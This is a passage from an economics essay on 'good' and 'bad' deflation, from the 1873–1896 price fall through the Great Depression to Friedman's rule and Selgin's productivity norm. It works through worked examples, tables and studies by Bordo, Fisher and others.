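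Others did well. According to Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn't* (2026), factory workers' wages rose, consumers paid less, and shareholders gained. Someone who bought a broad range of American shares in late 1872 would have had twice as much purchasing power seven years later, and six times the original sum by 1900.

Money wages may explain some of the discontent. American money income per head fell by about 16 percent between 1880 and 1896, although 1896 was a slump year, while British money income per head rose by 25 percent from 1879 to 1896. According to Friedman and Schwartz, American money wages rose in the 1870s and fell in the 1880s, and this was one reason for growing labour unrest. Workers whose pay fell by less than prices were better off, but many did not think so.

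Contemporaries offered many explanations. In November 1890 a reviewer in The Spectator, a London weekly, listed wars, bad harvests, speculation, overproduction, expensive gold, cheap silver, and tariffs or the lack of them, but thought the statistics supported none of these.

### The demand for silver

People who blamed falling prices on a shortage of gold wanted more money in circulation. Until 1873, American law let anyone bring silver or gold to the mint and have it made into dollars. Congress dropped the silver dollar that year, just before new mines and falling European demand made silver cheap. Opponents later called the law the "Crime of '73". In 1874, President Grant vetoed a bill that would have increased the money supply.

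The campaign reached its height in 1896, when the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan for president on a promise to coin silver without limit at 16 ounces of silver to one of gold. Silver was worth only about half that much on the market, so mine owners would have rushed to have it coined, increasing the quantity of money and raising prices. Creditors would have been repaid in dollars that bought less. William McKinley, who defended gold, beat Bryan by 271 electoral votes to 176 and by 51 percent of the popular vote to 46.7. The Dangerous Economist (2026), an economics blog, reproduces these figures from a review of Ahamed's book. The reviewer argues that many wage earners had no reason to want higher prices.

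In Europe, farmers and manufacturers were more likely to ask for tariffs. O'Rourke found that the tariffs raised rents. British manufacturers campaigned for "fair trade", meaning tariffs against countries that taxed British goods.

Ahamed's history attributes much of the fall in prices to the decision to abandon silver. James (2026), in *When Globalization Unravels*, argues that the true cause was a supply shock from globalisation, since the steamship made food cheaper, which hurt farmers and helped people in towns. Both explanations can be right, because the price level depends on both spending and output. More silver coins would have raised American prices however cheap grain became. But they would not have restored farmers' position relative to everyone else, because cheaper transport had changed relative prices.

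### Where gold flows

Economists have to allow for trade to separate the effect of gold from that of better technology. Suppose the world has two countries like the economy in the earlier examples, each with 1,000 units of gold as money, total spending of 5,000 and output of 5,000 baskets. One country's output then rises to 6,250 baskets. Without trade, its price level would again fall to 0.80.

With trade, the productive country's cheaper goods attract foreign buyers, and its own people buy less abroad. Foreigners pay for the difference in gold. This increases the money supply in the productive country and reduces it in the other, so prices rise in the first and fall in the second until they are equal. The world then has 2,000 units of gold, spending of 10,000 and output of 11,250 baskets, so the price level is 0.89 in both countries. The productive country ends up with about 1,111 units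 of gold and the other with 889.

The outcome depends on how much of the world gets the better technology.

| Share of world output that grows by a quarter | Price level after gold has moved |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.998 |
| 50 percent | 0.89 |
| 100 percent | 0.80 |

A productivity gain in one small country has almost no lasting effect on its price level, because the country can import gold from the rest of the world. If productivity rises everywhere, the gain has its full effect on prices, because every country is short of gold and none can import it from the others.

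### Separating money from productivity

In the NBER paper *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), Michael Bordo, John Landon-Lane and Angela Redish tried to determine what caused the deflation and whether it hurt output. They used annual figures for broad money, real GDP and the GDP deflator in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913, when all three were on the gold standard.

They began with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each year's growth in prices, output and money from the growth of all three in the previous two years. Whatever the equations fail to predict is a surprise, which can have a mix of causes. For example, prices might fall by more than expected because gold was scarce or because the harvest was good.

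The economists assumed that each year's surprises combine three independent shocks. A money supply shock is a change in the quantity of money, a supply shock is a change in what the economy can produce, and a demand shock is a temporary change in spending or in how much money people want to hold. Separating the shocks requires nine numbers, one for the effect of each shock on each of the three variables. The variances and correlations of the surprises give only six equations, so the economists took three more conditions from theory about long-run effects.

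| Long-run effect on | Money supply shock | Supply shock | Demand shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Unrestricted | Zero | Zero |
| Output | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Zero |
| Money | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |

The zero effect of supply shocks on prices comes from the gold flows described above. A productivity gain lowers a country's prices for a while, gold flows in, and prices return to the world level. Economists often also assume that money has no long-run effect on output, but that assumption did not fit the data for the United States and Britain, so the three left it out.

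Thirty-four years is a short record for estimating so many unknowns, so they pooled the countries, assuming that each responded to its recent past in the same way. A statistical test did not reject this assumption. Then they added only the money shocks to a baseline of trend growth and checked how closely the result followed the actual path of prices and output. They did the same for each of the other shocks.

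Money shocks alone reproduced the path of prices in Britain, Germany and the United States. Supply shocks lowered prices for a short time, but the effect was too small to matter. But they explained virtually all the ups and downs of output in Britain and Germany, and most of those in the United States, where money shocks also mattered in several years. The results were similar for the deflationary years from 1880 to 1896 alone, although that left just 14 usable years per country.

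The economists also added the world gold stock to the equations. A 1 percent increase in gold eventually raised prices and money by 1 percent and left output unchanged, as gold standard theory predicts. But prices fell at first, which the theory does not predict. The economists suggest that the low prices may have caused the increase in gold, since low prices make gold more valuable and draw more of it into monetary use.

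They conclude that the deflation was "primarily good", meaning that it did little harm to output, not that cheaper production caused it. They estimate that the main cause was monetary, and that output suffered little because the short-run aggregate supply curve was steep. When spending fell, firms cut their prices a lot and their production only a little. Ferreira and colleagues, who studied seven centuries of British data, give some reason for doubt. They found that the main shock behind British business cycles changed between about 1850 and 1900, from one that moved prices and output in opposite directions to one that moved them together, as changes in spending usually do.

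The method is also poorly suited to detecting a worldwide fall in production costs. Steel and steamships made goods cheaper in all three countries at once, and the supply shocks the method identified were correlated across them. Cheaper production worldwide permanently lowers the world price level, as in the last row of the gold table, but the method rules out any permanent effect of supply on prices. Some of the effect would therefore show up as a money supply shock, which the authors say could be read as a change in the world price level. A steady yearly improvement would instead become part of the baseline trend, so the replay would not attribute it to any shock.

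These problems weaken the claim that money alone drove prices, but they matter less for the other result. If falling prices had badly damaged production, money shocks would probably have explained more of the movement in output.

### Why the American results differ

Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish (2010) returned to the question in *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold*, adding France. They separated the effects of shocks to the world price level, each country's gold stock, domestic supply and domestic demand. In the European countries, supply again drove output, and money had no lasting effect on it. In the United States, they found both good deflation, caused by better production, and bad deflation, caused by weak demand.

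American banking is a plausible reason. Most American banks had a single office, and the country had no central bank to lend to them in a panic, so seasonal swings in the demand for money, such as farmers' need for cash at harvest, were enough to strain the system. The 2004 paper already linked the larger role of money in American output to this banking system.

Canada complicates this explanation. Canadian banks had many branches and suffered fewer panics, yet Bordo and Redish's 2003 study found that money had more effect on output there than in the United States. The study measured this by calculating how much of the error in a ten-year forecast came from each kind of shock.

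| Share of ten-year forecast error | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Prices: money supply shocks | 81% | 86% |
| Prices: supply shocks | 6% | 11% |
| Output: money supply shocks | 13% | 18% |
| Output: supply shocks | 77% | 76% |

A money shock changed output for about two years in the United States but had a lasting effect in Canada. The paper could not fully explain this difference. One possible reason it gives is that Canadian banks held smaller reserves and made proportionately more loans, so a shortage of money led to a larger cut in credit. It did not test debt deflation, in which falling prices make debts harder to repay and borrowers cut their spending. Both countries grew more slowly before 1896 than after, which the paper attributes mostly to coincidence.

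### New gold and rising prices

The deflation ended after 1896. New mines in South Africa, and to a lesser extent in Australia and the Klondike in Canada, had begun to raise gold output sharply a few years earlier. Miners also began to use cyanide to extract gold from low-grade ore. Falling prices encouraged mining, because governments bought gold at a fixed price while wages and supplies got cheaper. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff, whom the 2004 paper cites, argued that gold production rose in response to the low price level.

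American money growth rose from 4.9 percent a year in 1880–96 to 7.8 percent in 1896–1913. Output growth also rose, from 2.5 to 4.4 percent a year, which on its own would have pushed prices down faster. But prices rose about 1.9 percent a year, and by 1913 they were 39 percent higher than in 1896. In Canada, output grew even faster, at 6.5 percent a year, and prices rose 2.1 percent. In a passage quoted in *A Theory of Value Growth* (2026), Friedman and Schwartz concluded that it made little difference to American growth whether prices were generally rising or falling.

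British workers did worse once prices began to rise after 1896. The economist Arthur Pigou, whom Selgin quotes, wrote in 1924 that real wages had risen during the twenty years before 1896 and then stopped rising. Excluding people who moved into better-paid occupations, real wages fell between the late 1890s and the First World War. Pigou's comparison does not prove that rising prices were the cause, since British productivity growth may also have slowed.

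## The 1920s and the Great Depression: falling costs, then falling spending

American output grew by almost a quarter between 1923 and 1929 while prices stayed flat. Better technology was lowering production costs, but total spending grew about as fast as output. Between 1929 and 1933 the technology was still there, but spending collapsed, and output and prices both fell by about a quarter.

### Stable prices in the 1920s

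*Great Depression*, an article on a libertarian website, attributes much of the growth of the 1920s to new technologies, including electrification and the internal combustion engine. The table gives Friedman and Schwartz's estimates of income and prices, as Selgin reproduces them.

| | 1923 | 1929 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 111.9 | 121.8 | +9% |
| Total nominal income ($ billion) | 74.1 | 90.3 | +22% |
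| Total real income ($ billion, 1929 prices) | 73.5 | 90.3 | +23% |
| Nominal income per head | $662 | $742 | +12% |
| Real income per head | $656 | $742 | +13% |
| Price deflator (1929 = 100) | 100.9 | 100.0 | −1% |

Spending grew by 3.4 percent a year and output by 3.5 percent, so prices fell by about 0.1 percent a year. Most of the growth in spending came from growth in the money supply. Broad money grew by 4.6 percent a year between July 1921 and August 1929, and velocity changed little.

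If total spending had stayed at its 1923 level, the deflator would have fallen to 82 by 1929. If spending had grown only as fast as the population, the deflator would have fallen to about 89, a decline of roughly 2 percent a year. A productivity norm would have led to a decline close to the second one.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, won praise for keeping prices steady. The British economist John Maynard Keynes called its management of the dollar from 1923 to 1928 a "triumph" in a 1930 passage quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation.

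### The case that stable prices hid inflation

Some economists of the time disagreed, including Dennis Robertson in Britain, Friedrich Hayek, and John H. Williams at Harvard. They thought the 1920s were a period of "relative inflation", in which prices rose relative to production costs even though the price level was flat.

The economy of 100 workers illustrates their argument. Suppose productivity rises by a fifth, so output grows from 5,000 to 6,000 units and the cost per unit falls from 1 to 0.83. If spending stays at 5,000, the price also falls to 0.83 and firms make no extra profit. If the central bank lets spending rise to 6,000, the price stays at 1. Wages usually adjust slowly, so for a time firms still pay 5,000 in wages and keep the other 1,000 as profit.

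Share prices rise too, because they depend on the profits investors expect. But firms compete for workers, and once the wage has risen from 50 to 60, the extra profit is gone. Anyone who bought shares expecting that profit to last has paid too much. Spending would have to grow faster than wages again to restore the profit, and that would raise prices unless productivity also jumped again.

Credit strengthens the effect. New money usually enters the economy through bank lending, which can hold interest rates below the neutral rate, the real rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Economists in the 1920s called this the natural rate. Cheap loans encourage people to buy shares and firms to build factories. Robertson called the result forced saving, because firms buy machines with newly created money and households get fewer goods than they would have if prices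 had fallen. He wrote in 1928 that the Federal Reserve could not be wholly absolved of having "burgled the public".

Selgin's main evidence is a sample of 99 industrial companies, whose profits rose from $416 million in 1924 to $1,065 million in 1929. Total money income rose by only 20 percent in those years. Between 1923 and 1929, total wages rose by about 6 percent while money income rose by 22 percent.

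These figures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about the whole economy. 1924 was a recession year, which makes the later rise look larger. The 99 companies' extra $649 million was about 4 percent of the growth in national income. Profits can also grow faster than wages under any monetary policy when firms face little competition, as in the example of the single owner of translation software.

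In 1937 the Federal Reserve's governing board moved towards the critics' view. It accepted in the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* that unstable conditions could develop while prices were stable, as they had in the 1920s, and said that a falling price level would have done more for stability.

### The monetarist reply

Monetarists believe that changes in the quantity of money explain most large swings in total spending. They argue that a central bank can hardly have been reckless if prices did not rise. "Far from being an inflationary decade, the twenties were the reverse," Friedman and Schwartz wrote, as quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation. In the monetarists' view, stable prices were a success, and the disaster came from abandoning them after 1929.

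Selgin argues that falling prices can't explain the stock market crash of October 1929. Prices and velocity were practically flat in the twelve months before the crash, and the money supply was still growing. Share prices could have stayed high only if profits kept rising, which would have required open inflation because costs were catching up.

Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *The Course of Money, Income, Prices, Velocity, and Interest Rates*, date the start of the slump to August 1929, two months before the stock market crash. Over those two months, industrial production fell at an annual rate of 20 percent and wholesale prices at about 7.5 percent. According to the blog Uneasy Money, Friedman thought the slump began as an ordinary downturn, which the Federal Reserve caused by tightening credit to stop speculation in shares. Hayek's side blamed the Federal Reserve for lending too freely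 in the years before, and both criticisms could be right.

In a 2006 article, Milton Friedman compared the American boom of the 1920s with Japan's in the 1980s and America's in the 1990s. All three followed rapid technological change, and share prices rose by nearly the same amount in each. Money grew most slowly in the 1920s, yet American shares rose slightly more then than in the 1990s, which counts against the idea that monetary expansion determined the size of the boom. Friedman treated technology as the main cause of the booms and money as a secondary one.

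The two sides disagree much less about the 1930s. Selgin thinks relative inflation was a major cause of the boom and crash but probably played only a minor part in the length and severity of the Depression. He also criticises the deflationary advice that Hayek and other Austrian-school economists gave during the slump.

### How spending collapsed from 1929 to 1933

The table combines three series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Domestic Product*, *Real Gross Domestic Product* and *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, with Friedman and Schwartz's figures for broad money.

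| | Total spending ($ billion) | Real output ($ billion, 2017 prices) | GDP deflator (2017 = 100) | Change in money from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 104.6 | 1,191 | 8.78 | |
| 1930 | 92.2 | 1,090 | 8.46 | −2% |
| 1931 | 77.4 | 1,020 | 7.59 | −7% |
| 1932 | 59.5 | 888 | 6.70 | −17% |
| 1933 | 57.2 | 877 | 6.51 | −12% |
| Whole period | −45% | −26% | −26% | −33% |

Lower output on its own raises prices. If spending had stayed at its 1929 level, the 26 percent drop in output would have raised the price level by 36 percent. Prices instead fell by 26 percent, so the fall in spending accounts for the whole fall in prices.

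Friedman and Schwartz used an older measure of income, on which money income fell by 53 percent and real income by 36 percent. With their figures, the four terms of the quantity equation in 1933, as fractions of their 1929 values, are:

M × V = 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47

P × Y = 0.73 × 0.64 = 0.47

The money supply fell by a third and velocity by nearly a third. Real income per head in 1933 was about the same as in 1908, although none of the technical progress made in between had been lost. Machines and workers were idle. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?*, unemployment reached 25 percent.

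At first, velocity fell much more than the money stock. Between August 1929 and October 1930, the money stock shrank by only 2.6 percent, but personal income fell by 16 percent and industrial production by 26 percent. The stock market crash had cut Standard and Poor's index of 90 shares from 254 in early September 1929 to 162 on 29 October. Friedman and Schwartz think the crash made households and firms less willing to spend and more anxious to hold money.

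Then banks began to fail, 256 in November 1930 and 352 in December. One was the Bank of United States in New York, an ordinary commercial bank despite its name and the largest that had ever failed in the country. The state's banking superintendent thought it was solvent, and the head of the New York Federal Reserve Bank devised a merger to save it, but other New York banks withdrew their support. By 1933 some 7,000 banks had failed, nearly a third of the total.

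When frightened depositors withdraw cash, the money supply can shrink by much more than the amount they withdraw. Suppose banks hold 10 in reserve against 100 of deposits and have lent out the other 90. If depositors withdraw 5, the banks have only 5 left in reserve. To get back to a reserve of one tenth, they have to shrink deposits to 50 by calling in loans. Borrowers repay out of their deposits, and those deposits then cease to exist. The public's money falls from 100, all in deposits, to 55, of which 5 is cash and 50 is deposits.

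Friedman and Schwartz argue that the Federal Reserve could have prevented the fall in money, and that money income could hardly have dropped by more than half if it had done so. Economists were again debating why the slump was so long and severe nearly half a century after it began (Schwartz 1987, *Understanding 1929-1933*). Up to October 1930, spending fell much faster than money, which supports the view that something other than money started the slump. The figures for the next three years support Friedman and Schwartz.

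Friedman's later comparison of what followed three booms also supports the monetarist side. The money supply fell sharply in the United States in the 1930s, was stable and then rose slowly in Japan in the 1990s, and rose quickly in the United States after 2001. Nominal GDP was weakest in the first case and strongest in the third. Friedman called this the equivalent of a controlled experiment, but the cases come from different countries and decades and differ in other ways too.

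A steep fall in prices does not always bring a collapse in output. The economist Randall Parker notes that American wholesale prices fell by 46 percent between 1920 and 1921, while output fell by only about 2 percent by Christina Romer's revised estimates. Romer attributes this to a fall in spending that came just as production, especially in farming, was improving.

### Fisher's debt deflation

Irving Fisher had bought shares with borrowed money and lost his fortune in the crash. In 1933 he published an explanation of why some slumps become so severe. Fisher, in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions*, argued that two conditions do most of the damage: too much debt at the start, followed soon afterwards by falling prices. He set out how one leads to the other in nine steps:

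1. Borrowers or lenders take fright, and borrowers sell goods, shares and property in a hurry to repay their debts.
2. Repaying bank loans reduces deposits, and people spend their remaining money more slowly.
3. The price level falls.
4. The net worth of businesses falls by more than prices, because their debts have not shrunk, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall in the same way.
6. Firms that are losing money cut output and jobs.
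7. People become pessimistic.
8. They hoard money, so velocity falls further.
9. Nominal interest rates fall, but real interest rates rise because prices are falling.

Fisher stressed that he listed the steps in logical order, and that in practice they overlap and repeat. For example, hoarding leads to runs on banks, which reduce deposits again.

Suppose a merchant has 1,000 units of goods worth $1 each and owes a bank $500, so the merchant's net worth is $500. The price level then falls by a quarter. The goods are now worth $750 and the debt is still $500, so the merchant's net worth has halved to $250. The bank asks for $100 back. The merchant has to sell about 133 units to raise it, instead of 100. After repaying a fifth of the loan, the merchant still owes $400, which is worth about 533 units at the new price, compared with 500 units for the whole loan before prices fell.

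One merchant's sales would not affect the price level, but when thousands of borrowers sell goods and repay loans at once, they push it down. Each borrower is acting sensibly, yet in Fisher's words, "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." Their remaining debts grow in real terms whenever prices fall by a larger percentage than the debts do.

Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 percent while the dollar had gained 75 percent in purchasing power. Real debt had therefore risen by 40 percent:

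0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40

The result depends heavily on the price index. A 75 percent gain in the dollar means that prices had fallen by 43 percent, more than most measures show. If wholesale prices fell by 37 percent, as *Great Depression* reports, real debt rose by 27 percent. With the GDP deflator for 1933, it rose by only 8 percent. The paradox holds with all three figures, though it is much weaker with the deflator, the broadest index. Debt also grew relative to income. Nominal debt fell by 20 percent while total spending fell by 45 percent, which raised the ratio of debt to income by about 45 percent.

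One objection to Fisher was that falling prices only move wealth from borrowers to lenders, who can spend it instead. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, answered that this holds for a small fall in prices. In a severe fall, borrowers default and the value of their collateral drops, so banks lose money too and cut lending even to sound businesses.

In Fisher's theory, technology can also help cause depressions. He thought the most common reason for heavy borrowing was the chance of unusually large profits, such as from inventions or new industries. Someone who expects to earn 100 percent a year on money borrowed at 6 percent will be tempted to borrow a lot. Fisher listed inventions among the causes of the debts of 1929, along with war debts and low interest rates. The productivity gains of the 1920s may therefore have helped cause the Depression by leading people to borrow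 to profit from them, though the gains themselves did no harm.

His remedy was reflation, which meant raising prices to the average level at which people had taken on their debts and then keeping them there. He credited the recovery that began in March 1933 to President Franklin Roosevelt's policy of raising prices. Real output grew by 11 percent in 1934, and the deflator rose by 5 percent. But when output passed its 1929 level by 1936, the deflator was still 19 percent below its 1929 level, so the economy recovered without a full return to the old prices.

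### Bailey's borrower

The British writer Samuel Bailey argued in *Money and its vicissitudes in value* (1837) that whether falling prices harm borrowers in this way depends on why prices fall. Selgin revived his example, in which A lends B £100 for a year and prices unexpectedly halve before B repays.

Suppose B earns £200 a year, a basket of goods costs £1, and the loan carries no interest. The last row of the table adds a case that Bailey's example leaves out.

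| What happens during the year | Price of a basket | B's income | Baskets the £100 repayment is worth | Baskets B has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | £1.00 | £200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total spending halves | £0.50 | £100 | 200 | 0 |
| Output per worker doubles, spending stays the same | £0.50 | £200 | 200 | 200 |
| Output per worker doubles, spending doubles | £1.00 | £400 | 100 | 300 |
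| Output per worker doubles elsewhere, B's income halves | £0.50 | £100 | 200 | 0 |

When spending halves, A gains at B's expense, because B still earns the equivalent of 200 baskets but has to give up all of them instead of half. When output per worker doubles, A also receives 200 baskets, but B keeps 200, twice as many as if nothing had changed. Bailey concluded that a fall in prices caused by higher output per worker was no reason to interfere with the contract.

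The borrower, B, would have done even better if the central bank had doubled spending to keep prices stable, because B would then have received the lender's share of the improvement as well as their own. The economist Gottfried Haberler described this difference as a missed gain rather than a loss.

Selgin adds that the two might have agreed on the same loan if they had known what was coming. Lenders generally accept a lower nominal interest rate when they expect prices to fall, but rates also tend to be higher when people expect incomes to grow. These adjustments cancel out when prices fall as fast as productivity grows, as in Selgin's example of the machine and the bonds. The British economist Kevin Dowd questioned why lenders should share in productivity gains at all. Selgin answers that he aims to keep real interest rates close to what people with perfect foresight would have agreed,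 though he accepts that fairness alone can't settle the matter.

Bailey's argument works for B because B's money income stays at £200. B does not need to become more productive. A hairdresser whose wage holds steady while everything else gets cheaper can repay the loan as easily as a factory worker.

The last row shows a borrower who doesn't share in the gain. Suppose B is a farmer who sells 200 sacks of wheat a year. Other farmers buy better machines and the price of wheat falls from £1 to 50p a sack, but B's harvest stays the same. B now earns £100, which would still buy 200 baskets, but the repayment takes all of it. For B, the result is the same as a collapse in spending, even though the country as a whole is much richer.

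Between these extremes, B is no worse off than if nothing had changed as long as money income is at least £150, because the £50 left after repayment still buys 100 baskets. B can therefore lose up to a quarter of the original income without harm. With a larger loan of £150, B would be worse off after losing more than an eighth. Bailey's argument therefore holds for borrowers on average when total spending is steady, but a particular borrower can still be worse off.

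If B's income had followed average American money income per head from 1923 to 1929, B would have had about 125 baskets left after repaying, compared with the 100 B expected. If spending per head had instead stayed constant and prices had fallen by 12 percent, B would have had about 113. If B's income had followed total American spending from 1929 to 1933, B would have had about 13.

American farmers were in a similar position to the farmer in the last row, except that the collapse in spending also hurt them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *SCB Centennial Poster 1930s* reports that farm product prices fell below their 1913 level in 1931, and that farm real estate lost 31.4 percent of its value between 1930 and 1935. With that average decline, a farmer who borrowed more than about 69 percent of a farm's value in 1930 and repaid none of it by 1935 owed more than the farm was worth.

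## Should prices be allowed to fall? The argument from 1969 to today

Until the early 1930s, according to Selgin, at least as many well-known economists wanted prices to fall as productivity rose as wanted a stable price level. After the Depression, economists turned their attention to full employment and nearly forgot the idea. Milton Friedman revived the case for falling prices in 1969, but his argument did not depend on productivity.

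### The Friedman rule

Friedman's essay *The Optimum Quantity of Money* begins with an imaginary society that has 1,000 pieces of paper, each labelled one dollar. The number of pieces hardly matters, because if there were 100 times as many, every price would be 100 times as high. But people keep money for payments and emergencies, so they care how much it buys. In the real world, Friedman noted, people held cash worth about a tenth of a year's income.

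Cash pays no interest, so people who hold it give up what a bond would have paid them. If the real interest rate is 3 percent and inflation is 2 percent, bonds pay about 5 percent, and a household that keeps $1,000 in cash gives up about $50 a year. To reduce that loss, the household holds less cash, so it makes more trips to the bank and has a smaller reserve for emergencies.

But the household is economising on money, which a central bank can create at almost no cost. Friedman concluded that holding money should also cost people nothing, which requires a nominal interest rate of zero. The nominal rate is zero when prices fall each year at the real rate of interest, so with a real rate of 3 percent, prices should fall by about 3 percent a year. Economists call this the Friedman rule.

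Deflation may add little to the benefit of zero inflation. *Zero Inflation and the Friedman Rule* (1997), an article in the Richmond Fed's journal, compares the benefits of different inflation rates using estimates of how much money people want to hold. In this comparison, moving from 5 percent inflation to zero yields about 90 percent of the benefit of moving from 5 percent inflation to the best rate of deflation.

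Friedman did not offer the rule as a practical policy. Sanches (2012) writes in *The Optimum Quantity of Money* that most work in monetary theory has tried to identify situations in which the rule fails. It can fail when firms are slow to change their prices. In the model in *Optimal Monetary Policy* (2002), the best policy is still mild deflation, but the nominal interest rate stays above zero.

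Another criticism of the Friedman rule is that countries with interest rates near zero, such as the United States in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s, have usually done badly, as *The sub-optimality of the Friedman rule and the optimum quantity of money* points out. These cases are weak evidence against the rule, because low spending had pushed interest rates down, but they explain why few central bankers want to try it.

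### Selgin's productivity norm

Selgin argues that prices should be allowed to fall when goods become cheaper to make, because the lower price level carries useful information. He compares stabilising the price level to making a barometer's readings predictable while the weather stays as changeable as ever.

A productivity norm and a zero-inflation rule require the same response to many events. Under either rule, the central bank creates more money when velocity falls because people are holding their money longer. It also creates more money when more people start working, because otherwise the average money wage would have to fall.

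If better machines raise output, a central bank that wants zero inflation creates enough money to hold prices up, while one that follows a productivity norm leaves total spending unchanged and lets prices fall. If a war or a bad harvest cuts output, the first has to reduce spending to hold prices down, while the second lets them rise.

Selgin applies this to the oil and food shortages of the early 1970s. American output fell by 1.7 percent between 1973 and 1975. Some monetarists wanted to tighten money until inflation stopped, and other economists wanted to expand it to protect jobs, but Selgin would have done neither. If total spending had grown only with the population, prices would have risen by about 3 percent over the two years. They instead rose by 16 percent because total spending grew by 14 percent.

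The norm has two versions. Total spending grows as fast as hours worked under a labour productivity norm, and as fast as a weighted average of labour and capital under a total factor productivity norm. The table compares the rules for an economy in which hours grow by 1 percent a year, capital by 4 percent and total factor productivity by 1 percent. Workers receive 70 percent of income and the real interest rate is 4 percent. Output then grows by 2.9 percent a year, of which 0.7 percentage points come from labour, 1.2 from capital and 1.0 from better methods.

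| Rule | Total spending | Prices | Average money wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent inflation | +4.9% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| Zero inflation | +2.9% | 0 | +1.9% |
| Total factor productivity norm | +1.9% | −1.0% | +0.9% |
| Labour productivity norm | +1.0% | −1.9% | 0 |
| Friedman rule | −1.1% | −4.0% | −2.1% |

The real wage rises by 1.9 percent a year in every row. Selgin leans towards the total factor productivity version, partly because it is a compromise between the labour version and zero inflation. American total factor productivity grew by about 2 percent a year from 1948 to 1976, so under that version prices would have fallen by more than 40 percent over the period, whereas they actually nearly tripled.

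Neither rule is easy to follow exactly, because central banks can't measure output or capital precisely and velocity changes unpredictably. But Selgin argues that the forecasts required for a productivity norm are easier to make, because the supply of labour and capital grows much more steadily than output. In American data from 1948 to 1981, the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how widely it varies, was 2.7 percentage points for output and 1.0 for labour.

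### Why bonds would pay 5 percent or 9.2 percent

Selgin's example of a £10,000 machine shows how these rules affect interest rates. The machine earns £500 a year and becomes 4 percent more productive every year.

Under a productivity norm, falling prices cancel out the extra output, so an investor who buys a machine has £10,500 after a year, and bonds still pay 5 percent in money terms. But that £10,500 buys 4 percent more than it would have a year earlier:

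1.05 × 1.04 = 1.092

The real return is 9.2 percent.

Now suppose the central bank keeps prices stable, which means letting total spending grow by 4 percent a year. The machine makes £520 worth of goods. The machine's price rises to £10,400, since it will also earn more in every later year. The buyer ends up with £10,920, a money return of 9.2 percent. Nobody would hold a bond that paid 5 percent, so the interest rate rises to 9.2 percent.

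Investors get the same real return either way, but people who hold cash do not. The last column of the table shows the results of the Friedman rule for the same economy.

| | Productivity norm | Stable prices | Friedman rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in prices | −3.8% | 0 | −8.4% |
| Yearly change in money incomes | 0 | +4% | −4.8% |
| Money interest rate on bonds | 5% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Real return on bonds | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
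| Real return on cash | 4% | 0 | 9.2% |
| Interest given up on £1,000 of cash | £50 | £92 | £0 |

People hold more cash under a productivity norm than under stable prices, so the norm comes closer to Friedman's ideal. Reaching that ideal would require prices to fall faster than productivity rises, and money wages to fall every year. Selgin doubts that the benefit would be worth the disruption.

The example assumes that the real interest rate rises by the full 4 points when machines improve faster. If it rises by less, bonds pay less than 5 percent under a productivity norm, and the central bank has less room to cut interest rates in a recession.

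### Money wages resist cuts

George Akerlof, William Dickens and George Perry argued in a 1996 article, which Selgin summarises, that an economy needs some inflation to reach full employment. Suppose demand falls in one industry and wages there have to drop by 3 percent compared with wages elsewhere. If the average money wage is rising by 4 percent a year, firms there can give a 1 percent raise. If the average is flat, they have to cut pay by 3 percent, which workers resist much more than a small raise, so firms lay people off instead.

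Selgin replies that a firm facing a temporary drop in demand often keeps its staff on their old wages to preserve goodwill. If the drop is permanent, he argues, workers should move to growing industries, and layoffs push them to do so. Inflation could save their jobs only by keeping them in industries that no longer need them. Selgin adds that anyone who rejects falling prices because they require more wage cuts should also reject zero inflation, since it requires more wage cuts than 3 percent inflation. That argument applies to supporters of zero inflation, but not to Akerlof, Dickens and Perry, who want inflation to be positive.

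The reply also assumes that workers can move easily between industries. In *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm* (The Money Illusion, 2009), the economist Scott Sumner accepts most of Selgin's theory but doubts this assumption. Workers have different skills, and changing industries is expensive, so declining industries often need to cut real wages. If the average wage is flat, they can do that only by cutting money wages.

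Sumner's alternative is to have the central bank target money wages, which might grow by 2 percent a year. If workers' share of income is constant, prices then follow from productivity:

price growth = 2 − growth in output per hour

When productivity grows by 2 percent a year, prices are stable. If productivity growth rises to 4 percent, prices fall by 2 percent a year, and if productivity falls by 1 percent, prices rise by 3 percent. The price level still reflects changes in productivity, as Selgin wants, but firms in declining industries can let their pay fall 2 percent a year behind other wages by holding it flat. A firm needing the 3 percent reduction in the earlier example would have to cut pay by only 1 percent.

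Sumner expects it to be hard to win public support for either version, because workers might not believe that a central bank could freeze average money wages without affecting their real wages. Caratelli and Halperin's 2025 model leads to a similar rule for a different reason. In their baseline case, the best policy is to stabilise money wages when changing a price is costly and productivity grows unevenly across industries.

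### Interest rates can't fall far below zero

Central banks usually respond to a recession by cutting interest rates. Cash pays no interest, so if bonds and deposits paid much less than zero, people would hold cash instead. Several central banks were able to set rates slightly below zero in the 2010s because large amounts of cash are expensive to store.

Deflation leaves a central bank less room to cut interest rates. Suppose the neutral interest rate is 1 percent in real terms. With 2 percent inflation, the neutral money rate is 3 percent, so the central bank can cut by 3 points before reaching zero. With stable prices, it can cut by only 1 point. With the 1.9 percent deflation of the labour productivity norm in the table, the neutral money rate would be −0.9 percent, so money would be too tight even in a normal year with the rate at zero. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by about 5 points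 between September 2007 and December 2008.

Selgin answers with the machine example. When prices fall because productivity is growing, the real return on investment is also higher, so money interest rates do not fall. Selgin concludes that a productivity norm is unlikely ever to push these rates below zero. That holds if the neutral real rate exceeds the growth rate of productivity. Sumner isn't sure the real rate on government bonds always does, because people accept a lower return on an asset that is so easy to sell.

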